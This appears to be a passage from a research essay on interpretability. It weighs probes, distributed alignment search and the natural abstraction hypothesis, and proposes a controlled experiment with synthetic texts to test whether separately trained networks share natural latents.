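This case matters in practice because a classifier that reads activations can easily pick up the wrong property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of a task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite networks that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. They also note that when researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the network never used the head.

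Readable but unused information may be less common than such examples suggest. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested three architectures on five tasks that use recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It checked whether a probe could read each of many known signal features and whether erasing the feature made the network less accurate. All three architectures relied on 50 of the features in at least two tasks and on another seven in exactly one task. For six more, the three architectures did not all give the same result on any task. No feature was readable but unused across all the tasks. But erasing a feature is a cruder test than swapping its value, and the study did not test whether the features were natural latents.

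*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used artificial data to control which features mattered. Training strengthened the relevant features but only partly suppressed the others. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured the one that was easier to read from its activations before training. A worksheet's format could therefore remain readable just because it appears on every line of the input. Finding the format in a trained network is weak evidence that the network learned it, unless it is harder to find in an untrained one.

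### Swapping variables between separately trained networks

The experiment closest to what is needed swaps variables between networks. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained recurrent networks and small transformers to read a string of up to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. The method learns a rotation for each network's activations, then copies part of the rotated activations from one network's run into another's. The swap succeeds if the second network then produces the number of responses implied by the first network's count. Grant tests swaps in both directions and reports the worse score.

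Swaps between recurrent networks worked well, and swapping as few as four of their 128 dimensions was enough. In representational similarity analysis, the input layers of two such networks looked rather dissimilar, although swaps between those layers succeeded. Between a recurrent network and a transformer, the similarity scores for the hidden layers looked high, but the swaps mostly failed. Earlier work had found that these transformers recount the items at every step instead of keeping a running total, so there was no stored total to swap.

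Grant doesn't discuss natural latents, but the task contains an exact one. If the observables are the items and the responses, the count is a natural latent because it can be determined from either one and they are independent given the count. The recurrent networks and the transformers thus learned the same task from data with the same natural latent, but only the recurrent networks kept it in a state that another network could use. This is some evidence that a natural latent in the data need not become a stored variable in every successful network. It doesn't contradict the translation theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that some function exists, and Grant allowed only scaled rotations.

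Other networks had to respond with the remainder after dividing the count by four, or with the count rounded to a multiple of three. DAS found a single number variable in these networks too, but the representations of number differed between tasks. We should expect this difference if naturalness matters, because the responses no longer reveal the full count and the natural latent is now the remainder or the rounded count. We should also expect it if only the task matters, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

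*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a network that learned to classify inputs perfectly by both an easy feature and a hard one. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard feature for about 5%. Networks trained only on hard features could even score as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features. Similarity scores are therefore a poor way to find out whether networks share a variable.

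The same result shows that ease of learning is a confound. A property repeated on every line is usually easier to learn than one that combines distant parts of a text. If networks share natural latents more often than other variables, it may be because natural latents are easier to learn. A fair comparison needs natural and unnatural variables that are similarly hard to learn.

One untried proposal, from a reader of Wentworth's posts, is to train a network to output a variable that makes the parts of the data independent, with a penalty for every bit the variable carries. A natural latent is the smallest such variable, so the training should find one if it exists, without anyone having to guess it beforehand. Researchers could then check whether ordinary networks contain the same variable.

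### One set of texts and two questions

A decisive experiment could give every network the same texts, so that naturalness stays fixed, and change only the question the network must answer. The observables are the two halves of each text, which have ten lines each. Every line starts with two marks, each a circle or a square. The two marks match on every line in 45% of the texts and differ on every line in the rest. The first half contains a random digit A, and the second half contains a random digit B. Everything else is random filler.

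The pattern of the marks and the carry of A + B are both yes-or-no variables, each with an entropy of 0.99 bits. The pattern is an exact natural latent between the halves. The carry has a redundancy error of 0.71 bits. Its mediation error is 1.42 bits here, because once we know the carry, the halves still share the 0.99 bits of the pattern and the 0.42 bits from the digits.

After the text, the network reads another digit, D, and must output either D or D + 1. Which one depends on the carry for some networks and on the pattern for others.

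| Variable | In networks asked about the pattern | In networks asked about the carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Natural and used | Natural but unused |
| Carry | Neither | Used but not natural |

The digit D makes the swaps more informative. Suppose the base text has a carry and D = 3, so the answer is 4, and the counterfactual text has no carry and D = 7, so the answer is 7. Swapping only the carry should give 3, which is neither text's ordinary answer. Using pairs of marks instead of a visible format makes the pattern harder to learn, because the network has to compare the marks. Researchers would still need to adjust the two variables until networks learned them at about the same speed.

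Half the networks in each group should also learn to predict the text, symbol by symbol. These networks need the pattern to predict the second mark on each line. Without them, the experiment wouldn't test natural latents fairly, because Wentworth and Lorell's reasons for expecting natural latents don't apply to a network trained only to answer questions about the carry. Given Grant's results, each group should include both recurrent networks and transformers, with at least ten networks of each type, each starting from different random weights.

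### Measurements in each network

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes several strengths of claim about a feature, from "some decoder can recover it" to "changing it moves behaviour through the claimed pathway". The experiment needs evidence at both ends of this scale, and it also needs a measure of translation:

1. Train a linear classifier to read each variable from the activations, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on an untrained network.
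2. Use DAS to search for both variables in every network, including the networks whose question ignores them. Allow only linear maps of a fixed small size. Test on pairs of digits, filler words and text lengths that the search never saw, and count separately the swaps that should change the answer.
3. Measure how much uncertainty about one network's variable remains once we know another network's variable, in both directions.

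Searching for the carry in a network asked about the pattern tests the method itself. The correct answers in that network don't depend on A or B, so if the search makes the network's answers follow the carry, it has created a connection that the network doesn't ordinarily use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which is harmless in some cases but not in others. Researchers should therefore record how far the swapped activations lie from ordinary ones.

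The translation measurement can mislead if researchers find the pattern in both networks by training on the same labels, because the labels will make the two variables agree. One solution is to build some networks so that all their information about the text passes through four binary units. The 16 possible settings form a code that the network learns on its own. Researchers can read this code without an alignment map and count how often each setting in one network occurs with each setting in another.

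Translation must be measured in each direction because it may not be symmetric. If one network's code records only the pattern and another's also records the carry, the pattern-only code can be fully predicted from the other, but predicting in the opposite direction leaves 0.99 bits unknown. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) rejects ordinary mutual information for a related purpose, because a symmetric quantity can't show how well one representation predicts another.

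Researchers can also compare these codes with the theorem's bound, treating one network's code as the mediator and the other's as the redundant latent. This setup meets Wentworth and Lorell's requirement of identical predictions, because both codes are functions of the same texts and all the probabilities come from the known process that generated the texts. For the same reason, the bound can't fail, so a measured violation would show only that one of the estimates is wrong.

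A useful experiment would compare the bound with how well networks' codes actually translate into each other. Two codes translate perfectly if both record only the pattern or both record only the carry. The bound is zero for the pattern, but for the carry it is 1.42 + 2 × 0.71 = 2.84 bits, which guarantees nothing. If networks share the carry, that would show that a common task can produce agreement even where naturalness gives no reason to expect it.

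### Separating naturalness from usefulness

Networks that predict the text need the pattern, so its appearance in all of them could be due to its usefulness alone. A variation on the experiment separates the two. New networks read the first half and predict the marks in the second half, again through a narrow code. In some proportion of the texts, the second half has the opposite pattern to the first:

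| Texts in which the second half reverses the pattern | Mediation error of the first half's pattern (bits) | Its redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.88 |

In all three versions, the first half's pattern is exactly what a network needs to predict the second half as well as possible, but it is a natural latent only in the first. If separately trained networks agree on the pattern equally well at 0% and 30%, usefulness is enough to explain the agreement. If agreement falls as the redundancy error rises, even after each network has reached the best possible accuracy, naturalness predicts a drop that usefulness does not.

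Equal agreement seems more likely, because the network can read the pattern in the first half however unreliably the second half repeats it. This result would be consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst case, but it would suggest that trained networks are much more alike than the Bobs in the theorem and so can share many variables that aren't natural latents. Naturalness might still matter for networks that sometimes receive only one half of the text, and randomly hiding a half during training would test that.

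### Results that would count against each account

Researchers should commit to an interpretation of each result before they train anything:

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Networks share variables with large redundancy errors as readily as natural latents of equal difficulty and usefulness | Naturalness as the explanation for shared concepts |
| Networks predict the text equally well, but no simple map translates one network's pattern into another's | The natural abstraction hypothesis |
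| On unseen inputs, the linear search finds the carry as easily in untrained networks, or in networks asked about the pattern, as in networks asked about the carry | High IIA as evidence that a network uses a variable |
| The search misses the carry in a narrow code that plainly records it | The search method |
| Networks trained only to answer questions about the carry discard the pattern | Neither account |
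| Networks asked about the carry all share it | Neither account |
| IIA for the carry is low in an ordinary network | The particular algorithm or alignment map |
| Translation is worse than the bound allows | The estimates |

None of these results would refute the theorems or the definition of causal abstraction. They concern what people infer from them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the harder of the two to test. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first had a concept of blue, few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the second never saw colour. The translation theorem doesn't predict a shared concept here either, because the systems do not share their observables. But a defender could explain away any failure by finding some difference in inputs, goals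 or capacity afterwards. The proposed experiment prevents this by giving the networks in each comparison the same texts and the same objective.

In causal abstraction, too many hypotheses can succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every way of matching neurons to an algorithm's variables. For a network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true, they tried two algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five units, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. The median number of mappings rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest.

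These results already refute, for small networks, the claim that a perfect IIA identifies the one algorithm a network runs. They leave open the weaker claim that the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of the interventions tested, and Méloux and colleagues suggest this may be enough for someone who wants only to predict or control a network. They also found that the number of valid mappings fell as networks were trained on more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. The experiment should therefore include networks that answer both questions. It should also test a rival algorithm that stores A and B separately and computes the carry only when it reaches D, since that algorithm gives the same answers without keeping a carry in the layers before the question.
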